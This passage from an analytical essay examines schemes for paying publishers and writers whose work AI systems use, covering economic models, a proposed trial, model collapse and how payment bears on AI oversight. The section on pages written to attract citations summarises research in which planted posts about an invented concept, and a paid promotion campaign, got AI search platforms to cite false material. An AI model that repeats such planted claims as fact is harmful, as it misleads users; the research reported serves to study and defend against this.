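| AI, no payment for data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| AI, payment for data | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0% |

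The AI's quality and price are the same in the last two rows, so the differences between them come from payment alone. With payment, the weaker creator loses all its customers, but its income rises more than sixfold. Both creators earn more, but customers as a group are worse off. If the AI were slightly better, the better creator would lose its remaining customers too.

Payment doesn't produce extra work in this example. Both creators stay with or without it, and the quality of their work is fixed. Payment changes who uses the work. A newspaper in the weaker creator's position would still report, but mainly for an AI company, and few people would read its articles directly.

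The comparison with news is loose, because an AI company doesn't set newspapers' subscription prices. But Google decides how prominently to show links. If it needs newspapers to stay open and doesn't pay them, it has some reason to keep sending them readers. A payment large enough to keep them open would weaken that reason.

### A bonus for work that earns enough

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, studies a platform where creators can make content by hand, at a cost, or have AI make it for free. AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. The platform can't tell whether an item was made by hand or by AI, so it can't pay only for human work. Instead, it pays a fixed bonus for every item whose earnings reach a threshold.

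The bonus works because people can aim at a neglected subject, while AI in this model produces items at random. Suppose an item on a neglected subject costs $40 to make by hand and earns $50, for a profit of $10. An AI item brings an average profit of $20, so the creator uses AI. The platform then offers a $15 bonus for any item that earns at least $45, which raises the profit on the handmade item to $25. If one AI item in ten earns that much, the average profit from AI rises only to $21.50, and the creator works by hand. As others do the same, earnings from neglected subjects fall until working by hand and using AI are about equally attractive.

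Chaimanowong finds that a well-chosen threshold brings more valuable handmade work and raises the platform's profit, because consumers find more that they like. Some thresholds lead to no stable outcome, and some creators always keep using AI.

The scheme is attractive because the platform needs only earnings figures, which it already has. But in the model, handmade work costs the same for everyone, and earnings measure its value. The lead investigation costs far more than most articles and matters to one town, so it could easily earn too little to meet a threshold that a popular celebrity article would pass. A skilled person who tells an AI system exactly what to make could also cover neglected subjects, but Chaimanowong leaves such people out of the main model.

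### Why the models disagree

Payment increases AI's share of the market in Luo and colleagues' model, where the platform owns the AI and pays creators for training data whether or not customers buy their work. It reduces AI's share in Chaimanowong's model, where creators use AI themselves and the platform pays only for work that consumers like. This suggests that paying for work readers like would protect human writing better than paying for training data.

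Two papers also make opposite predictions about what happens when creators go unpaid. Dai and colleagues assume that creators have no other customers, and predict that they will stop working. Luo and colleagues assume that creators can leave and take their data with them, and predict that the platform will protect their sales. Most publishers are between these two cases. They have readers of their own, but they lose a lot by refusing Google, and they can't undo the training a company has already done on their articles.

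Leave-one-out payments favour work that nobody else has done, while the AI company in *Market Design for AI* cuts back most on that work. The results differ because Anagnostides and colleagues fix the budget in advance, so the platform gains nothing by paying out less, whereas Dai and colleagues let the company choose how much to buy. A revenue share with a fixed percentage, or a pool with a fixed fee, is closer to a fixed budget. Google's pilot has no announced budget, so it is closer to letting the company choose.

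The four models show the direction in which writers and companies would respond under certain assumptions, but none estimates how much new writing a dollar would buy. Their disagreements show how much the results depend on those assumptions.

### People who write for other reasons

Most people who edit Wikipedia or answer questions on Stack Overflow don't weigh pay against effort. They may enjoy the work, want to help, or like being known for their knowledge. Contributions to Chinese Wikipedia fell after it was blocked. No money was involved, so the drop suggests that having an audience matters a lot to contributors.

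Small payments would probably do little to motivate programmers who answer questions online for free. At $0.001 a fetch, an answer that AI companies fetched 5,000 times would earn $5. If the answer took half an hour to write, that is $10 an hour, which is less than most programmers earn and might make a favour feel like a badly paid job. Larger payments would attract people who want the money, including some who would submit AI-generated answers in bulk.

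Paying for answers would also not fix Stack Overflow's main shortage, which is of questions. Paying $20 for an answer to each of the 969 questions asked in September 2026 would have cost less than $20,000, but would not have brought back the programmers who now ask a chatbot. Rewarding people for publishing tested solutions that they found with a chatbot's help might help more.

Some of the models can include these motives. Ohayon and colleagues divide up attention instead of money, and Chaimanowong notes that what a creator gains from a "like" may be purely social. An AI company could name the person whose answer it used, tell them how many people it had helped, and invite readers to correct the original page. This would cost little and restore some of the audience that AI answers take away. It would plausibly work better than money, but the evidence so far is about losing an audience on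 the site itself, and a monthly count of AI answers may not feel like having readers.

### When the publisher keeps the payment

All these models pay the person who bears the cost of writing, but in practice the payment often goes to someone else. Suppose an article takes a freelancer $1,000 worth of time, a newspaper pays $600 for it, and an AI company pays the newspaper $1,500. The article is worth writing, but the freelancer will refuse unless the newspaper passes on at least $400. A newspaper that expects the $1,500 has good reason to pay the freelancer more. It has much less reason if the money arrives two years later, comes as a lump sum for the whole archive, or is too unpredictable to plan around.

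A newspaper pays its reporters' wages and decides what they investigate, so paying the newspaper can lead to more reporting even if the reporters never get a bonus. People who write books and academic articles usually do the work before the publisher pays anything, so a licence fee that the publisher keeps gives them no reason to write more. Similarly, a fee that Reddit keeps gives its users no reason to post more.

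### A trial that could measure the response

Google's pilot can't show how much writing results from payment. Publishers chose whether to join, and Davies and Guaglione found that small and midsize ones were keener than large ones. Those who joined may differ from those who refused in many other ways. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, also reports that participants find it hard to track their payments from month to month, which makes it hard for editors to respond to the incentive.

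A better trial would randomly assign newspapers to three groups for at least two years, long enough for them to hire reporters. Newspapers in the first group would get nothing, those in the second would each get a flat $30,000 a year, and those in the third would get an average of $30,000 a year, divided by a published rule according to how much AI answers used each paper's new reporting. If both paid groups did more reporting than the unpaid group, by the same amount, the money itself would matter, but if only the third group did more, tying payment to use would matter.

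The trial should count original investigations instead of articles. People who don't know which newspapers received money should do the counting. They should also check whether neighbouring newspapers publish fewer investigations, since a newspaper could spend its payment on hiring a rival's reporter. Assigning all newspapers in a region to the same group would reduce that problem but require more newspapers.

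Suppose newspapers average four investigations a year, with a standard deviation of three. A trial would need about 141 newspapers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one extra investigation a year, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Paying two groups for two years would cost about $17 million. That is a large sum for researchers, but Google or OpenAI could easily afford it, and either company could run the trial by varying what it pays.

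If the payment led to one extra investigation a year, each extra investigation would have cost $30,000, twice what the lead investigation cost. Half of the money would have gone to other things, and a grant for each investigation might be a cheaper way to get more of them. If the payment led to two extra investigations a year, the newspapers would have spent nearly all of it on reporting.

A similar trial could test recognition. An AI company and a site such as Stack Overflow could randomly assign volunteers to receive a small payment, a monthly report of how many people their answers had helped, or neither. They could then compare how many useful answers each group wrote over the following year.

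## Whether payment supports the reliable information that oversight needs

Oversight, the work of checking what AI systems say and do, needs writing that someone has worked to get right, not just more articles. Some of that writing has to come from people who don't depend on those systems or the companies behind them.

### What checkers take from human writing

The simplest way to check an AI answer is to compare it with a source that no AI system wrote. A parent who gets a chatbot answer that a school's water is safe can read a newspaper's investigation and learn that it isn't. Asking another chatbot is a weaker check, because both may have learned from the same inaccurate page.

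Researchers make the same comparison on a larger scale. Suzgun and colleagues could test six chatbots on recent news because BBC journalists had already established what happened. If the BBC had used those chatbots to write its stories, the test would have measured little more than whether the chatbots' answers matched their own earlier output.

Where nobody has published an answer, researchers need an expert's judgement. A toxicologist reading the chatbot's advice about lead might notice that it left out a warning for parents who mix infant formula with tap water. Automated tests often rely on earlier human judgements too. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used an AI model to grade answers to 1,000 questions by comparing them with reference answers that people had checked.

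People also depend on reporters to learn what AI companies do and what goes wrong. The Information, for example, reported on Google's payments to publishers. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews then presented them as true. An AI company has little reason to publicise a test like that.

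### Model collapse

Oversight is also easier if new models learn from text that earlier models didn't write. If a new model learns an error from an earlier model's text, comparing the two models won't reveal the error.

Training models on other models' output can cause damage that researchers call "model collapse". Rare material disappears first. Suppose one in 100 articles about a town mentions lead. If a model imitates those articles perfectly and writes 100 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions lead. In that case, a model trained only on the new articles cannot recover the missing fact.

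Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger in a 2024 paper in Nature. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new ones, trained the next generation on those, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more errors and more repetition. Farchy and Blain treat such results as an economic reason to pay for culture. They argue that without funding, people might stop producing new and varied work, and the AI models trained on it would degrade.

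Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the popular version of this story is exaggerated. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. In an earlier version of Shumailov's experiment, for example, the model's error in predicting real text rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level, which would count as collapse under only some of the definitions.

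Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the experiments' design. Many of the early studies trained each new model only on its predecessor's output and discarded all earlier data. AI companies instead keep the old human text as AI-written text accumulates beside it. In that case, both experiments and proofs indicate that a model's average error stops growing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't expect a catastrophe, but they do expect models to lose some rare material. They can't say how much or how quickly.

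Other theoretical results also depend on conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the accumulated data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Model non-collapse* (2025) studies the simpler task of estimating how often each item on a list occurs, and finds that collapse is avoidable if every new batch has some chance of including real data. Both settings are much simpler than a commercial language model, and the results show that collapse isn't inevitable but don't guarantee that it won't happen.

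The 2026 literature has not settled the matter. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the published evidence about recently released models "mixed". *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) notes that earlier analyses followed a single chain of models, whereas thousands of real models draw on the same web, so one model's errors can spread to many others. It cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered, but calls this a projection. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing rare material would most harm communities that already have little data.

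Something similar can happen much faster through retrieval, because nobody has to train a new model. Yu and colleagues, who work for the search company Naver, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They then added AI-written pages one at a time, each combining material from the originals. When AI-written pages made up two-thirds of the available pages, they made up about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%.

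Because accuracy stayed stable, a person who monitored only accuracy would not notice if ten apparently separate sources all repeated two original articles. If one of those articles were wrong, few of the other results could expose it. Yu and colleagues also added pages with deliberate errors. At the end of the test, these pages took up about 19% of the top results in a ranking system based on keywords, while one based on a language model kept nearly all of them out.

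In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question from web pages, turn its answer into an article, and then answer again with that article among its sources. After many rounds, the model gave essentially the same answer every time in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations. A single self-written article was sometimes enough to start this convergence, because the models cited their own writing more often than other pages of similar quality. But the simulations added no new human pages, and they left out questions with one correct factual answer, where agreement is desirable. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in the subject.

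All this is a weak argument for paying for human writing in general, because AI companies already have an enormous amount of it and can keep using it. It is a better argument for paying for rare and new information, such as the results of next year's water tests, which aren't in any archive.

### Where proofs, sensors and hired experts can do the work

In some fields, people can check AI systems without much new human writing. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts an AI system's proof, nobody needs a mathematician's article to confirm that the conclusion follows, though someone should still confirm that the formal statement matches the question. Programmers can run code to see whether it works.

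Synthetic data, which models generate for training, is also safest in these fields. A company can generate a million problems with solutions and keep only those that pass a reliable check. Selection works less well where quality is a matter of taste. Farchy and Blain describe research in which choosing the best AI-generated images before each round of training preserved image quality but reduced variety.

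Sensors can replace some reporting. A gauge can publish a river's height every minute for years, at far less cost than sending someone to look. Lead in a school's water is harder to monitor, because somebody has to decide which taps to sample and send the water to a laboratory. Running the taps beforehand can lower the reading, so a school that wanted a good result could publish genuine measurements that mislead parents. It might take a reporter to find out how the school took its samples.

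AI companies can also pay experts to test their chatbots. If 20 toxicologists each wrote 25 questions about lead and graded a chatbot's answers, the company would learn more about the chatbot's advice than it could from searching newspapers. But experts can test only for the problems they think of, and their tests wouldn't reveal that a particular school's pipes are corroding. The company that hires them may also decide whether anyone else sees the results.

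| Field | What can do much of the checking | What still needs people to investigate or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computer-checked proofs | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Programming | Running the code against tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Weather and river levels | Sensors | Where to place sensors and whether they are accurate |
| Medicine | Commissioned experts and trial data | Unexpected side effects and flaws in the trials |
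| Local government and company conduct | Public records, in part | What the records leave out or misstate |

Independent writing is therefore needed most in the last row, where the people who hold the facts may want to hide them. The conduct of AI companies also belongs in that row.

### Popular questions and rare emergencies

Most payment schemes pay by use, so the information that oversight needs may earn very little. Suppose an AI company pays one cent each time an answer uses a page. The lead investigation might appear in 2,000 answers in a year and earn $20. A list of the best air fryers, which took an afternoon to write, might appear in 500,000 answers and earn $5,000. The payments reflect how many people asked each question, but not what it cost to find the answer or how much harm a wrong answer could do.

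Some information is useful mainly because it already exists when something goes wrong. Suppose the newspaper tests the schools' water every year for $3,000 and finds no lead for 19 years. In the twentieth year, a child falls ill and a test finds lead. The old results then help doctors work out how long children have been drinking it. Twenty years of tests cost $60,000. If people ask 2,000 questions about the water in that final year and hardly any before, the AI company would have to pay $30 per answer to cover the tests.

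Checking may also add very little to the figures that determine payment. An auditor might read the investigation once and use it to correct a chatbot that thousands of parents rely on. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a single fetch by the auditor's software would earn the newspaper a tenth of a cent. Google's pilot pays nothing for confirming a fact, and the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) may pay less for confirmation than for display, although confirmation is the use that matters most for reliability.

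### A second report that confirms the first

A checker usually wants more than one source. Suppose a radio station hires a different laboratory to test one of the schools. Each laboratory is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the water was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. If one laboratory reports unsafe water, the chance that the water is safe is 10%. If both do, that chance falls to about 1.2%, whereas a copy of the first report would leave it at 10%.

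Under leave-one-out payment, the second test has the same effect on earnings as a copy. If the chatbot retrieves only the newspaper's and the station's articles, and each scores 0.9, both earn zero. Before the station published, the newspaper would have earned 0.9.

MaxShapley, the method Patel and colleagues designed, gives each article 0.45. The total stays at 0.9, so the station earns something only because the newspaper earns less. A newspaper that paid for both tests would earn no more than if it had paid for one.

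Patel and colleagues leave credit for corroboration to future work, but they sketch how it could function. When t sources support a point equally well, its value would be multiplied by

1 + λ × (t − 1)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, two articles that score 0.9 would be worth 1.35 together, or 0.675 each. A cap could stop the value rising indefinitely as more sources join.

The credit for corroboration can raise the newspaper's and the station's payments only when an answer has several points. If an AI company shares nine cents for an answer with one point, they get 4.5 cents each whatever λ is. If the answer also includes advice worth 0.9 from a single page, the test results' share of the payment rises from half without the credit to 60% with λ at 0.5.

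A report that contradicts the first could be even more useful to a checker. If the station's laboratory found no lead, the parent would want to know. But MaxShapley scores pages by how well they support the finished answer. If the chatbot ignored the station's result, the station would earn nothing, and the payment record would not show the disagreement.

### Pages written to attract citations

A payment rule can reward reliable information only if it is hard to earn the same money with false information. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published posts about it from ordinary accounts. Eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid a vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and one AI platform cited the vendor's posts within an hour.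 That was a single purchase, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

Many of the techniques sold for increasing AI citations seem not to work. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days. In their main dataset, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. The advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, probably because popular websites use such blocks more often. Page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website. Whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32%, and publishers can't observe those searches. Pages that closely matched people's questions did receive more citations.

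These findings are compatible, because a page about an invented concept has no competing pages, while thousands of pages discuss home internet service, the subject of Chen and Koudas's main dataset. The water in one town's schools is closer to the invented concept, since few pages are likely to discuss it. False pages may therefore be most likely to succeed on neglected local subjects, where a checker also has the fewest other sources.

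People who try to influence AI answers usually have something to sell. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes companies that publish articles ranking themselves as the best in their field, which AI Overviews then cite. A fee per citation would also give people with nothing to sell a reason to create fake pages. At one cent per citation, a $14 campaign would pay for itself after 1,400 citations.

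One obstacle is that the fee would normally go to the website's owner, so someone who posts on another company's platform would earn nothing unless the platform shared the money. In Liu and colleagues' tests, articles on a website they ran went uncited for a week, even after 40 posts. But platforms could earn fees from the false posts they host, which would give them less reason to remove those posts.

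Paying by volume tempts people to put quantity ahead of quality. Chaimanowong describes a fund at the stock-photography company Shutterstock that shares licensing income according to how much each person contributed. Unless the buyer can control quality, people can increase their share by submitting AI-generated work in bulk.

Competition for citations could also make honest pages worse. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) reports a simulation in which software repeatedly rewrote shopping pages to attract citations while the AI platform tried to discourage manipulation. Over five rounds, the pages' quality fell below its starting level, and one example page accumulated claims that the original didn't support. Publishers may behave better than the software did because they have reputations to protect.

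Google's spam policy has prohibited attempts to manipulate its AI answers since 15 May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026). Google told The Tyee for *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) that it has "robust protections against common forms of manipulation" and long experience of people gaming its systems for money. The threat of removal from search should deter an established newspaper, which would lose far more in readers than it could gain in fees, but it is a weaker deterrent to someone who can abandon one website and start another.

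### News organisations that report on companies that pay them

OpenAI pays News Corp, whose newspaper The Wall Street Journal reports on OpenAI. Fortune takes part in Parallel's payment scheme and has written about it, with a disclosure. Such arrangements make it harder for readers to rule out that a story was changed, though they don't prove that any was.

Research on advertising suggests that the risk that payment will bias coverage depends on the publication. In 2006, the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz reported that three personal-finance publications were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them. They found no such pattern in two national newspapers, which may have depended less on a single industry or kept their journalists further from their advertising staff.

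By that reasoning, the regional newspaper is at greater risk than a large media company. If it earned $13,800 a year from AI companies, as in the earlier example of a $46 million pool, those payments would equal about 9% of its $150,000 in advertising revenue. Losing them could mean cutting a part-time reporter.

The payment rule also affects how much pressure a company can put on a newspaper. Google keeps its pilot's formula secret, so if a newspaper's payment dropped a month after it criticised Google, the editor couldn't tell whether Google had retaliated. Google might never retaliate, but an editor who worries about it may avoid the next critical story. A pool that divides a fixed fee by a published rule gives each AI company much less influence over any one newspaper. A multi-year contract also protects a newsroom until it comes up for renewal.

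Publishers can also be biased against AI companies. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, and almost every newspaper loses money if AI answers keep readers away. Reporters may therefore be too ready to believe bad news about chatbots. Disclosure helps readers allow for bias in either direction, but an AI answer that summarises the article may leave the disclosure out. An AI company could include the disclosure whenever the answer concerns a company that pays the source.

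### Paying more for accuracy

One remedy is to multiply each source's use by a measure of its accuracy before dividing the money:

share of the pool = (use × accuracy) ÷ total of (use × accuracy) for all sources

Suppose a newspaper appears in 2,000 answers and 95% of its claims are correct, while a website that publishes unchecked AI-written articles appears in 8,000 answers and 60% of its claims are correct. If payment depends only on the number of appearances, the newspaper gets 20% of the money. Weighting appearances by accuracy raises its share to only 28%, because the website appears in four times as many answers. A minimum standard would have more effect. If sources below 90% accuracy received nothing, the newspaper would get all the money.

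Somebody would have to measure accuracy, which is expensive. If checking a claim costs $5, checking 100 claims from each of ILC's 3,000 members would cost $1.5 million, or 15% of a $10 million pool. Checking a third of the members each year would reduce this to 5%. A sample of 100 claims would easily distinguish 95% accuracy from 60%, but not from 90%, so these checks would be a fairer basis for excluding the worst sources than for ranking the good ones.

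Having an AI model compare claims with other pages would be cheaper, but it could penalise original reporting. Before the newspaper investigated lead in the water, the school district may have said that the water was safe, and a dozen websites may have repeated it. The newspaper's findings would then look inaccurate because they were new. The pool could hold back part of the payment until more evidence appeared, but a small newspaper might not be able to wait. It would be better to let publishers appeal to human reviewers who can examine the laboratory results.

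Xu, Guo and Xiong propose a reward that an AI platform could calculate automatically. Their system compares a page before and after its owner rewrites it, and gives the page a suspicion score if the changes resemble attempts to manipulate citations. It then lowers the score, up to a limit, for each fact that the new version presents more clearly and the old version supports. Pages with lower scores appear earlier in the material the model receives. In tests on three sets of questions, the system combined protection against manipulation with useful answers better than other defences did.

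This rewards clear presentation more than truth. If the old version contained a false reading for lead, the system could reward the owner for making that reading more prominent. A new investigation earns no credit because it has no old version, and a correction earns none because the old version doesn't support the corrected figure. The platform also gives visibility instead of money, and visibility is worth less to a newspaper if readers no longer click.

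Random audits with penalties would address deliberate fraud more directly. If an auditor checks one page in 50 and a dishonest publisher only has to repay the fee for that page, faking is still profitable. The penalty would need to be about 50 times what a false page earns. Exclusion from the pool could be enough to deter a publisher that earns long-term income from it. A new website would have little to lose, so the pool could hold a new member's payments for the first year.

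### Checking where facts came from and keeping them current

To pay for original reporting or real corroboration, the people running a payment pool must know where a page's facts came from. Labels that identify AI-written text only partly help. Chaimanowong notes that detection software often fails on output from unfamiliar models, and that editing a file or taking a screenshot can remove some watermarks and other markers. The labels also don't show whether the reporting is genuine, since an honest reporter may use AI to improve the wording of a real investigation and a person can invent test results without AI.

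A more useful record would describe the evidence. The newspaper could submit the laboratory's report, the test dates and a list of the taps it sampled. The pool could then confirm the tests with the laboratory, pay the newspaper as the original source, and recognise the radio station's results as separate evidence. The local blog would have no laboratory report to submit. If a story depends on confidential sources, an independent auditor could examine the evidence without passing it to the AI company. Such a record would establish who did the work, though the work could still contain mistakes.

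Information also has to be kept up to date to remain reliable. If the school district replaces its pipes, the lead investigation becomes outdated, but under pay by use it keeps earning the same amount whether or not anyone retests the water. The pool could offer $500 for a new, dated test when people still rely on an old one. This would suit product safety, medical guidance and software instructions, which can become dangerous when they are out of date.

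Paying publishers to correct their own errors would be a mistake, because they could earn more by making more errors. The pool could instead reward readers who find errors, and publishers that correct them quickly could keep their accuracy ratings. Taking the reward out of the publisher's fee would discourage carelessness but also encourage the publisher to deny errors.

### Money that doesn't depend on use

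None of these adjustments would pay for the 19 years of water tests that nobody asked about. Accuracy and provenance can multiply a payment for use, but if that payment is close to zero, the result will be too. For this kind of information, the newspaper needs a contract that pays for the work whether or not anyone reads the results, much as a town pays firefighters in years without a serious fire.

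A licensing pool could set aside part of its income for such contracts. If AI companies paid the pool $46 million a year and 10% went on running costs, a fifth of the remainder would be about $8.3 million, enough for 2,760 annual testing programmes at $3,000 each. The average member's payment for use would fall from $13,800 to $11,040. Members that rarely produce such work might object, but every member would benefit if AI companies paid more for a pool that contained information they couldn't get elsewhere.

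The choice of projects would still need protection from the companies that supply the money. A committee that wanted to please them might fund water tests but not investigations of chatbots. Public grants carry a similar risk of political pressure. Independent reviewers could reject incompetent proposals, and the pool could then choose among the rest by lottery. A lottery would sometimes pass over the best proposal, but it would prevent an AI company from deciding which reporters could afford to investigate it.
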